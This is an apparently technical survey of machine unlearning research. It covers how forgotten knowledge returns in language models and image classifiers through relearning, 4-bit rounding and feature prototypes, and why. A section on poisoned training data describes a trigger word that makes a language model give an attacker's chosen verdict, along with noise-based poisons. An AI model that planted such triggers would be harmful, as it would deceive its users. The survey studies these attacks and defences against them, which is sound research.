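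The retrained network can at least serve as a baseline. For birds, its recovery was so close to 100 percent that no method could exceed it by much. For gas pumps at layer 8, its recovery was 43.4 percent, and only one of the other 11 methods scored higher: L1-Sparse, which pushes many weights to zero. Against this baseline, the experiment offers little evidence that most of the methods left more information behind than retraining did.

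The zeros for EU-k may also have a simple explanation. Jang and colleagues don't state how many layers they reset. If they reset only layers after the one they tested, the tested layer was identical in the original and unlearned networks. The difference in the equation was then zero, so the test changed nothing and the accuracy stayed at zero, a perfect score, regardless of how many bird features the layer still contained.

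A control could show how much of the information the test itself supplies. The evaluator would insert the original network's amplified bird features while the unlearned network processes a picture of a truck. If the unlearned network answered "bird" about as often as it did in the original test, the information would be coming from the inserted features rather than from anything the network had kept.

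## Recovery through further training and compression

Researchers can also test for residual knowledge by relearning, which means training the unlearned model a little further and checking whether the forgotten answers return. Because relearning changes the weights, it can recover a fact that researchers can't find by questioning the model or examining its activations. In the toy network with a gate, for example, training on fact A also restored fact B. But training can also teach a model new facts, so a returned answer may come from the new data.

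### Why relearning needs a control

Suppose an evaluator trains an unlearned model on 20 questions and answers about an author it was meant to forget, until it gets all 20 right. A model that had never heard of the author could do the same after enough training. Many tests therefore measure how quickly the answers return, but Deeb and Roger object that the number of training steps means little by itself. If the answers return after 50 steps, the evaluator still needs to know how many steps a model with no residual knowledge would take to learn them.

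As Fazel and colleagues did, the evaluator should therefore give the same training to a control model that was never trained on the facts, and count only how far the unlearned model outscores it. When the facts are about invented authors, researchers can make a control with little compute. When the facts come from a large model's original training, making a control would mean repeating that training, so researchers usually choose relearning data that neither contain the tested answers nor make them easier to guess. A control should gain almost nothing from such data.

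The original model should get the same extra training. Such training can improve or damage any model, whether or not it has undergone unlearning, and the original's score afterwards indicates how much an unlearned model could recover.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They randomly split the facts targeted by unlearning into a set T for relearning and a set V for testing. The facts were independent, so learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, wouldn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If training on T brings back the answers in V, those answers must already have been in the weights.

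They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they filtered 3,260 of them down to 785. In each experiment, the model relearned 628 facts and was tested on 157 others. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing, because a model that has forgotten a fact should not know it in either format.

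They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent. They then calculated

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

The rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three kinds of knowledge. Weakening or dropping the retain term did not prevent recovery. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, relearning still restored most answers about the years of events.

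A recovery rate of 88 percent overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers. In a separate check, Deeb and Roger trained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others that it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2 percent, a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If the original model scores 80 percent after relearning and the unlearned one scores 70.4 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent. A model that never knew the facts but scored 31.2 percent would have a rate of 39 percent. Subtracting 31.2 points from both models' scores to correct for this gives (70.4 − 31.2) / (80 − 31.2), or about 80 percent, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

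The accuracies are also slightly too high, because Deeb and Roger reported the best result across several learning rates and six passes through the data. They estimate that the sampling error is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether relearning works when a model hides each fact separately. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. The first half still held all the birthdays, so the model had to hide them person by person. After unlearning, its accuracy was 35 percent on the forget set and 82 percent on the retain set. Training on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent. This makes the problem of separate gates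 in the toy network less worrying, although Deeb and Roger aren't sure that the result carries over to models that hide knowledge in more natural ways.

### Facts that a model learned during fine-tuning

When the model instead learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them without any frozen layers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, a model that never learned them would have a rate of about 31 percent, so almost nothing was recovered. The rate was still high after RMU.

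Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. Tests on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well a method removes knowledge from original training. TOFU and many of the comparisons that use it rely on such facts. But Deeb and Roger studied only one fine-tuned dataset, and an earlier version gave the opposite result, with relearning restoring the forgotten answers. Some names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer's question led them to find and replace the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

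Fine-tuned facts can still come back if the unlearning was light. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make the small language model Phi-1.5 forget ten authors from the TOFU dataset. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model on text that never mentioned those books. When asked to complete a list of one author's books, the original model answered "Le Petit Sultan", which was correct. The unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", but after retraining it gave the correct title again.

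In a second test, Hu and colleagues removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the Harry Potter material they used for relearning. Before relearning, the unlearned model generated text in which a character called Emily campaigned for the rights of house-elves. After relearning, it generated the name Hermione Granger instead. The name was therefore still in the weights after unlearning, but it may not have come from the text that the researchers had added and then unlearned, because Llama 2, the model in this test, had probably been trained on text about her originally.

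In both tests, relearning restored the missing words in more than 70 percent of cases when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went further. Longer relearning didn't always help. On TOFU, the success rate dropped after 40 steps of relearning.

Relearning can also bring back exact wording. Hu and colleagues trained an unlearned model on general descriptions of the main characters in Harry Potter, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the novels. The model then reproduced sentences it had memorized from one of the books.

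### Four outcomes of unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by two questions: whether relearning restores the forgotten knowledge, and whether the unlearning damaged the rest of the model. Let E(θ, S) be the accuracy of a model with weights θ on a dataset S. Write θ₀ for the original weights, θᵤ for the unlearned ones and θᵣ for the weights after relearning. The loss of accuracy after each stage is

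Δᵤ(S) = E(θ₀, S) − E(θᵤ, S)

Δᵣ(S) = E(θ₀, S) − E(θᵣ, S)

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if Δᵤ is close to zero on the retain set. Forgetting is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if it stays large. The two distinctions give four regimes, and the goal of unlearning is the irreversible, non-catastrophic one. Xu and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because they think the boundaries depend on the method and the task.

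Xu and colleagues applied relearning to Yi-6B, using the whole forget set, after sequences of requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on the forget set and the retain set, which was 78.9 / 65.5 before unlearning. The last column gives the regime they assign.

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | After unlearning | After relearning | Regime |
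|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 100 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 80.8 / 65.3 | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| Random labels | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 2.8 | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 6 | 71.6 / 59.4 | 71.2 / 59.4 | Reversible, non-catastrophic |

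Before relearning, the models had almost stopped working, with similar accuracies at both learning rates. Relearning completely restored the models at the lower rate, but the damage at the higher rate was permanent.

The label in the last row doesn't fit its figures, since accuracy on the forget set did not recover. The relearning itself seems to have harmed the model, whose score on grade-school mathematics fell from 24.7 percent after unlearning to 2.0 percent after relearning. A failure to recover may therefore mean that the relearning was too aggressive, and gentler training might have restored more in the other runs at this rate too.

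A single deletion request gives a clearer example of reversible forgetting. In the mildest setting, gradient ascent with a KL term lowered accuracy on the forget set to 71.0 percent, and relearning raised it to about 77 percent. Xu and colleagues also call this non-catastrophic. But unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by 7.0 points, compared with 7.9 points on the forget set, so the method was hardly selective.

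Some relearned models did better on the forget set than the original model. After 100 unlearning requests with NPO and a KL term, relearning brought accuracy to 83.8 percent, about five points above the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have helped the model organise what it knew. A simpler explanation is that relearning gave the model an extra pass through the forget set. Giving the original model the same training, as Deeb and Roger did, would have distinguished the two explanations.

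### A case that looked irreversible

Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to reach the ideal regime. It combines gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten data. After 50 requests, Yi-6B's accuracy was 27.8 percent on the forget set and 51.4 percent on the retain set. Relearning on an equal amount of unrelated data raised these figures only to 31.5 and 53.5 percent. In a milder run, relearning on half of the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set from 37.8 to 46.9 percent.

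Two other models behaved similarly after relearning on unrelated data. Qwen3-8B started at 78.3 percent on the forget set, fell to 48.5 percent after unlearning and recovered to 53.2 percent. Llama 3 8B fell from 76.4 to 42.6 percent and recovered to 49.8 percent.

Xu and colleagues call these results only "seemingly irreversible" because this relearning used none of the forgotten data. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore most of a model's performance. Yi-6B also lost 14.1 points on the retain set in the stronger unlearning run. The method clearly lowered accuracy more on the forget set than on the retain set, but the tests don't establish that it removed the information.

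### Recovery from unrelated data

With enough relearning data, the choice of data matters less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues took a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero after 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent. They trained copies of it on the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the forget set for different amounts of relearning data, given as a share of the forget set's size.

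| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Unrelated text could have restored the model's general command of language, though it can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts. The model had probably lost that command, because a slightly gentler run left it with only 6.2 percent accuracy on the retain set. If accuracy here means the share of tokens predicted correctly, as is common for such texts, a model can score well on an abstract it has never seen just by knowing English and some science. Without a control model that never saw the forget set, nobody can tell how much of the 65.7 percent came from the forgotten texts themselves.

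An informal analysis from 2026 separated these effects by measuring general ability alongside the forgotten topic, after training six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For the model unlearned with RMU, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, close to the original model's 73.2 percent. Its score on MMLU, which measures general ability, fell slightly from 62.5 to 59.2 percent, so a general improvement can't explain the recovery. For the model unlearned with gradient difference, the biology score rose from 26.4 to 54.1 percent, but the MMLU score rose by a similar amount, from 24.9 to 54.7 percent. That model had scored close to chance on both tests, and training on the mathematics problems apparently restored much of its general ability.

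Even a correct multiple-choice answer may not reflect usable knowledge. One experiment changed the activations of two models unlearned with RMU or a variant of it, then had them write out answers to the questions where their choice had switched from wrong to right. Only 40 to 47 percent of these written answers contained reasoning that supported the correct choice. The rest contradicted the choice, made no sense or gave no support for it.

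For comparison, only 60 to 63 percent of the explanations supported the answer on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along. Much of the poor reasoning therefore seems to occur because unlearning damaged the models' writing, not because the recoveries were false. The sample was small, and the 40 to 47 percent applies to changed activations, not to relearning. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, although the person judging the answers knew which answers were which.

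This weakens any claim that rests on multiple-choice scores alone, including part of Deeb and Roger's. Because they used independent facts, relearning is unlikely to have taught the models the answers. But choosing the right year from four options is easier than stating it unprompted, which is easier than using it in an argument.

### Forgotten images

Evidence from image generators is mixed. George and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, reported that erased concepts can return when text-to-image generators are trained further. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) compared unlearned generators with a control retrained on only the retain set.

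Their method continues training on the retain set while trying to keep the gradient for the retain set, g_r, perpendicular to the gradient for the forget set, g_f. A step of size η that improves the retained images changes the loss on the forgotten ones by approximately

−η(g_r · g_f)

This is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so training on retained images should not restore the forgotten ones.

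Mandal and Gottwald trained the unlearned generators on the forgotten images again. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the unlearned generator relearned what it had lost more slowly than the control learned it, which they take as a sign of successful unlearning. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the unlearned generator relearned it faster than the control did, so the information was still in the weights.

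Slower relearning is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. A model that had simply lost the digit should learn it about as fast as the control. If it takes longer, the unlearning may have left something that interferes with relearning, and traces of the digit could still remain.

Relearning can also fail when a model still has useful information. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that existing relearning tests mostly failed to restore a forgotten class in image classifiers. Yet the classifiers' internal features still placed pictures of that class close together, apart from the others. Ha and colleagues therefore left the features alone and changed only the final layer. They averaged the features φ(x) of k pictures from the forgotten class,

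p = (1/k) · Σ φ(xᵢ)

and mixed this average, called a prototype, into the weights that the final layer uses to recognise the class. This restored the forgotten class in classifiers from various unlearning methods, sometimes with a single picture, while accuracy on the other classes fell by no more than one percentage point.

But good features can also group pictures of a class that the network never saw in training, and researchers use prototypes this way to teach networks new classes from a few examples. So the recovery is evidence of residual knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds what the same prototype achieves in a network retrained without the class.

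### How rounding can undo unlearning

Forgotten answers can also return without any new data. Many operators shrink a language model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the operator must round each original weight to the nearest one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this rounding can reverse unlearning.

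For a group of weights w and N bits, the step between neighbouring values is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and each weight becomes Δ · round(w/Δ). Suppose the largest weight in the group is 200. With 4 bits, the step is 200/8 = 25. With 8 bits, it is 200/128, or about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34, the two precisions give these results:

| | Original weight | Unlearned weight |
|---|---|---|
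| Full precision | 30 | 34 |
| 8 bits | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| 4 bits | 25 | 25 |

Quantizing the model to 4 bits erases the change made by unlearning. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens to most weights because unlearning changes them so little. Three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001 for unlearning, while the original training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003. The small rates and the retain term protect the model's utility, but they also keep its weights close to the original ones.

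The rounding doesn't restore the original model exactly. A weight that moves from 37 to 38 crosses a rounding boundary, so its 4-bit value jumps from 25 to 50. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 4 gives 16 percent of them a different 4-bit value, while the other 84 percent round to the same value as before unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on MUSE. The table gives scores for questions about the news articles, at full precision and after rounding the models' weights to 4 bits.

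| Model | Forget set, full | Forget set, 4 bits | Retain set, full | Retain set, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Ascent with KL term | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| NPO with retain term | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
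| NPO with KL term | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

After rounding, the four methods with a retain or KL term scored almost the same as the rounded original on both sets, so rounding reversed both the forgetting and the damage to retained knowledge. The retrained reference's score on the forget set rose by only 2.9 points, which shows that rounding doesn't produce these answers in a model that never read the articles. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two more elaborate 4-bit techniques, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

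Zhang and colleagues report that the methods that protect utility retained an average of 21 percent of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. These averages seem to include points that a reference model, which never trained on the forgotten text, would also get. For example, gradient ascent with a KL term scored 13.0 for copying the Harry Potter novels, compared with 99.8 for the original model, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 13 percent retention. But the reference model scored 14.3. The recovery after rounding is still unmistakable, because the score rose to 75.6 while the rounded reference model scored 13.6.

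If rounding undoes unlearning because the weight changes are too small, larger changes should survive it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with higher learning rates, limited to the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With gradient difference on the Harry Potter novels, the rounded model scored 4.8 on questions about the forget set, compared with 33.7 under the usual method. This supports their explanation, but the full-precision model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. For NPO with a KL term, their method stopped most word-for-word copying after rounding but left the model slightly better at answering questions about the books.

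Later results also suggest that rounding reverses only fairly small changes. Xu and colleagues rounded a Yi-6B model to 4 bits after 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent, and its accuracy on the forget set stayed at zero. Adding five examples from the forget set to the prompt didn't raise it, nor did adversarial prompts, but relearning on the forget set brought it back to 78.2 percent. An unlearned model that passes a quantisation test may therefore still recover with further training. However, TULIP, a newer method, also lost much of its forget quality when rounded to 4 bits.

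### Poisoned training data

Attackers can poison a model by altering a small part of its training data. If the operator later finds the altered examples, unlearning should undo their effect. Goel and colleagues studied cases where the operator finds only some of them. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested an easier case in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, giving eight unlearning methods every poisoned example as the forget set.

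The researchers poisoned image classifiers and language models. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, while others made the model misclassify chosen inputs. One attack made a language model give the attacker's chosen verdict on any review that contained a particular word. None of the eight methods removed the effects of every attack, even with a relatively large amount of computation, and their success depended on the task.

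Pawelczyk and colleagues also developed a poison that barely affects a model's accuracy but leaves a measurable trace. They add random Gaussian noise ξ, with standard deviation s, to some training images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take the clean version of each image and calculate g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. Then they compute

I = (g · ξ) / (s · ‖g‖)

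where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the model has no trace of the noise, the values of I follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training on the noise has left a trace, their average is above zero. For example, an average of 0.5 over 400 images would be ten standard errors above zero, far too much for chance.

As a control for this test, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with fresh noise that the model never saw. The test also needs no further training, which might supply the missing information, and it needs only one model, while some membership inference tests need hundreds. However, it detects traces of particular training images, and a model could lose all of these traces while keeping a general skill that it learned from the images.

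*MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, also found that the success of unlearning against poisoning varies with the attack and its setting. The researchers gave false labels to some of CIFAR-10's training images and then tried to remove the effect with several methods. L1-Sparse best balanced removing the effect with keeping the model useful. Another method, PGU, could not maintain the classifier's accuracy when the number of false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

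## Why the underlying structure survives

Relearning can bring back forgotten answers, but the weights responsible are hard to trace in a large language model and much easier to trace in a small network. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks whose knowledge can be read directly from the weights.

### Clauses that stay in the weights

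Each network receives a list of variables that are on or off, and must recognise whether they satisfy a logical formula. The formula consists of clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and is true if at least one clause is. Some neurons in the first layer detect clauses and have clearly positive weights for the variables in them. Others inhibit false alarms caused by stray variables. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as a concept, so a network has forgotten a concept when it no longer recognises inputs that satisfy that clause.

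Researchers compared three unlearning methods, which were gradient ascent, subtraction of a task vector, and distillation. In distillation, a new network with random starting weights learns to copy the original's answers on the clauses it should keep. They measured how much of the forgotten clause's encoding survived by the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after unlearning, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. They then trained the networks further on the forgotten clause, all clauses, or only the others. The table gives the median number of training rounds before a network again recognised 80 percent of the inputs for the forgotten clause, with a limit of 60 rounds.

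| Method | Distance, detecting neurons | Distance, inhibiting neurons | Forgotten clause | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the encoding almost unchanged, and training on the other clauses often restored the forgotten one. The distilled networks serve as a rough control because they had never trained on the forgotten clause. None of them learned it from the other clauses, so the restored clause must have come from what gradient ascent and task vectors left in the weights.

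The distance of about 1 is weaker evidence of removal than the failure to recover. A new network with random starting weights may use different neurons for the same clause, so its weights could be perpendicular to the original's even if it had learned everything.

### The way back

Training on other clauses might restore a forgotten one either because unlearning changed the weights so little that almost any further change could undo it, or because the training specifically reverses the edit. To distinguish these explanations, Kodama and colleagues measured what fraction of the later movement in each neuron's weights for a clause lay along the line of the original edit. The fraction is 1 if all the movement lay along that line. For movement in a random direction, it would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight.

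In formulas whose clauses shared no variables, the average fraction after training on unrelated clauses was 0.98 to 1.00 for task vectors and 0.96 to 0.99 for gradient ascent. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

The measure alone can't show this, because moving further from the original weights follows the same line. The task is also symmetric, with every variable in a clause playing the same role, so unlearning may lower a neuron's four weights for a clause equally, say from 1 to 0.9. Any later training that changes all four equally would then score 1, whatever its cause. The fractions were almost as high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against random drift than for a reversal aimed at the forgotten clause, although in the networks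 that recovered, the weights must have moved back far enough to restore the clause.

### Features shared with retained knowledge

Shared features could explain why training on one thing restores another. In Kodama and colleagues' formulas, training on the other clauses restored the forgotten clause more often when some of the clauses shared variables. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the share of failed recoveries fell from 54 to 17 percent, and the median recovery time fell from 37 rounds to 25. After unlearning with task vectors, no recoveries failed and the median time was 6 rounds.

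The knowledge graphs studied by Fazel and colleagues have a similar weakness, since retained and forgotten facts share the same lists of numbers for people and places. In one case, after unlearning with the GraphDPO method, the model initially ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained reference did. Further training on true facts then brought back about as much as GraphDPO had removed, even after subtracting the reference's own improvement.

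Removing knowledge also does more damage to other knowledge when the two share features. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six language models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They let biology articles change only a small, designated group of weights in zero to 100 percent of training steps, depending on the model, which separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then made each model forget biology.

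Under both RMU and a form of gradient difference, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the ordinary model did for the same amount of forgetting. Under a third method, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped. Restricting the training may also have changed other properties of the models, and the experiment didn't test whether the biology knowledge came back. But if erasing shared structure damages retained knowledge, a retain term will push training towards solutions that leave the structure in place.

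*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a geometric reason why erasing one feature can damage another. It studies small networks that compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, so several features have to share directions. In some networks, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along one line. Removing that line from the compressed state to erase B more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the output for B to stay near zero didn't affect A.

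If the two directions are close but not identical, a linear edit can remove B and keep A, but only by amplifying some other signals. With ρ as the cosine of the angle between A and B, the largest amplification must be at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

This is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 7.1 for ρ = 0.99, so separating almost parallel features can greatly magnify small disturbances.

After suppressing B, Samanta and colleagues restored a single number, the bias that had kept B's output below the threshold. The probability that the output ranked a random input containing B above one without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815. B was bound to survive in the compressed state because they had frozen the compression weights, but restoring the bias alone was enough to make much of it usable again.

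Once they let the compression weights change, the result was different. They trained a suppressed network only on its other 15 outputs, with no loss on B, and the length of B's contribution to the compressed state fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B occurred independently of the other features, so it only interfered with their reconstruction. If v is B's contribution, σ² is the variance of B and n is the number of outputs, the error on the retained outputs is approximately

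L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv

where H describes how strongly each direction of v disturbs those outputs. Training lowers the error by shrinking v in every direction that causes a disturbance. Even so, a flexible probe could still detect B, with a score of 0.718 compared with 0.931 before suppression and 0.5 for guessing.

Training on retained knowledge can therefore weaken a hidden feature as well as restore it. In the knowledge graphs, moving the shared numbers back helped the model judge the retained facts, whereas in these networks B was only a nuisance. Which case a language model more closely resembles probably depends on how useful the forgotten features are for the new training data. Samanta and colleagues don't claim their result applies to language models.

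The shared feature may also be the structure of a sentence rather than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the overlooked reason that models recover unlearned information after training on harmless text. This would matter particularly for datasets such as TOFU, where many answers about different authors follow the same sentence patterns.

### Neurons that mask the answer

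As Yang and colleagues found, unlearning can also leave most of the old features in place and strengthen neurons that oppose them. They estimated the influence of a neuron with activation h on the probability P of the forgotten answer as

A = h · ∂P/∂h

If h is 2 and the derivative ∂P/∂h is −0.1, the influence is −0.2, so the neuron works against the answer.

In Llama 3.2 3B, gradient difference reduced positive influence mainly in the last layers. The new opposition appeared mostly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. Yang and colleagues infer that these neurons cut the token-to-token connections the model needs to recall the fact. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, the inhibiting neurons also changed slightly more than the detecting ones, though both changed very little.

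If an answer is only masked, training that disturbs the masking neurons should bring it back. Yang and colleagues made models forget facts about celebrities, then retrained them on a tenth of these facts and tested them on others. They used only questions that the models had got wrong after unlearning, so accuracy started at zero. Retraining raised Llama's accuracy to 68 percent when the facts had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 53 percent with RMU, 48 percent with gradient difference and 18 percent with NPO.

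However, each question had three possible answers, so a model that just guessed again would get about 33 percent right. The first three results are well above that level, but the NPO result is not. When the researchers retrained Llama on ordinary instructions instead, no method exceeded about 33 percent, so this test gave no evidence of recovery. The same instructions raised Qwen 2.5 3B to 64 percent after gradient ascent, so harmless training did restore answers in that case.

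Yang and colleagues also tested whether masking causes the recovery by adding a penalty to gradient difference that discouraged negative influences from growing. With the penalty, Llama's accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the facts was 15 percent instead of 48 percent. On TOFU, the penalty reduced the overlap with the correct answers after similar retraining from 45 to 32 percent, but after training on ordinary instructions the overlap was 21 percent either way. Masking therefore seems to account for a good part of the recovery when the new data resemble the forgotten facts, though the penalty may also have changed the unlearning in other ways.

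### Paths between models

Both shared features and masking fit with another explanation, which is that unlearning stops too close to the original model. To examine this, researchers treat each model as a point in the space of all possible weights and test models along a path between two points. On a straight path from weights θ₁ to θ₂, the weights at position t are

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t from 0 to 1

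If the loss stays low all the way, the two models are linearly connected. A sudden rise in between is a barrier. Two models with a barrier on the straight path may still have a low-loss curve between them, which researchers find by training a point in the middle:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

Here θ₁₂ is the trained point that bends the curve. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) adapted this idea to unlearning. A path between two unlearned models must keep the loss low on the retain set and high on the forget set, so a sudden fall in the forget loss can also be a barrier.

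Cheng and Amiri moved in a straight line from an original model to an unlearned one. The model behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain regions. On MUSE, word-for-word copying declined before the ability to answer questions about the text. They describe this pattern as suppressing first and unlearning later. It suggests that a method may stop too early if it stops as soon as the exact wording disappears, although training does not necessarily pass through the intermediate points on the line.

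Cheng and Amiri also tested straight paths between unlearned models and retrained references. For most methods, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the path, even when the two models were about equally useful. Earlier research had linked linear connectivity to models that rely on similar features. Cheng and Amiri therefore conclude that most approximate methods work by different mechanisms from those of a retrained model, with NPO the only exception.

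A barrier doesn't prove that two networks use different mechanisms, because they can store the same thing in different places. Suppose a network's output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. One network stores a fact with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and its other weights at 0, and another stores it with a₂ = b₂ = 1 and its other weights at 0. Both output 1. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5 and the output is only 0.5, so there is a barrier even though both networks contain the same fact.

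*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires that models share the early part of their training, or that researchers rearrange their neurons to match. On TOFU, the original and the retrained reference are both fine-tuned copies of one base model, so a straight low-loss path between them is plausible, and its absence is much more informative than it would be for networks trained separately from the start.

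NPO's connection to retraining also doesn't prove that NPO removes information. In one of Cheng and Amiri's tests, privacy leakage varied between about −100 and +100 along a curve on which copying and question answering hardly changed, so neighbouring models can differ in what they reveal about the forgotten data.

### How far the weights move

If unlearned models stay too close to the original, moving them further away should make recovery harder. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this with small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). In the main experiment, the forget set contained 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, because a network retrained without typical ones usually still recognises them.

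After unlearning with several of the methods, the networks classified around 50 percent of these pictures correctly, close to the retrained reference. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the pictures rose to nearly 100 percent for some methods but stayed almost the same for the reference. The recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set, which the original network had already trained on, with test images.

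They measured how far each method had moved the weights by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes:

‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √(Σ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²)

The unlearning methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights only a little, while those that resisted better, such as L1-Sparse, had generally moved them further. To test directly whether moving the weights further helps, Siddiqui and colleagues tried two other methods. One trained the network on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights, and the other added random noise to all the weights before training on the retain set. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods.

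Another method created a barrier between the original and the unlearned network without moving the weights far, and it was less resistant to recovery. The distance the weights moved therefore predicted recovery better than barriers did. But the methods that resisted recovery best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

Moving the weights farther may matter because it forces a network to rebuild part of its knowledge from the retain set, as retraining does. Small weight changes also explained why rounding the weights restores answers in language models, but Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their classifiers. They suspect the results differ because language models have so many weights that unlearning changes each one very little.

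Some evidence from language models also supports the distance account. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that its method moved the weights further than DPO and NPO did and was significantly more resistant to relearning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared two ways of updating the weights with RMU. The one that moved hidden states further from their original positions led to less recovery after training on a tenth of the forget set. These comparisons also changed the method of unlearning, so they can't isolate the effect of distance.

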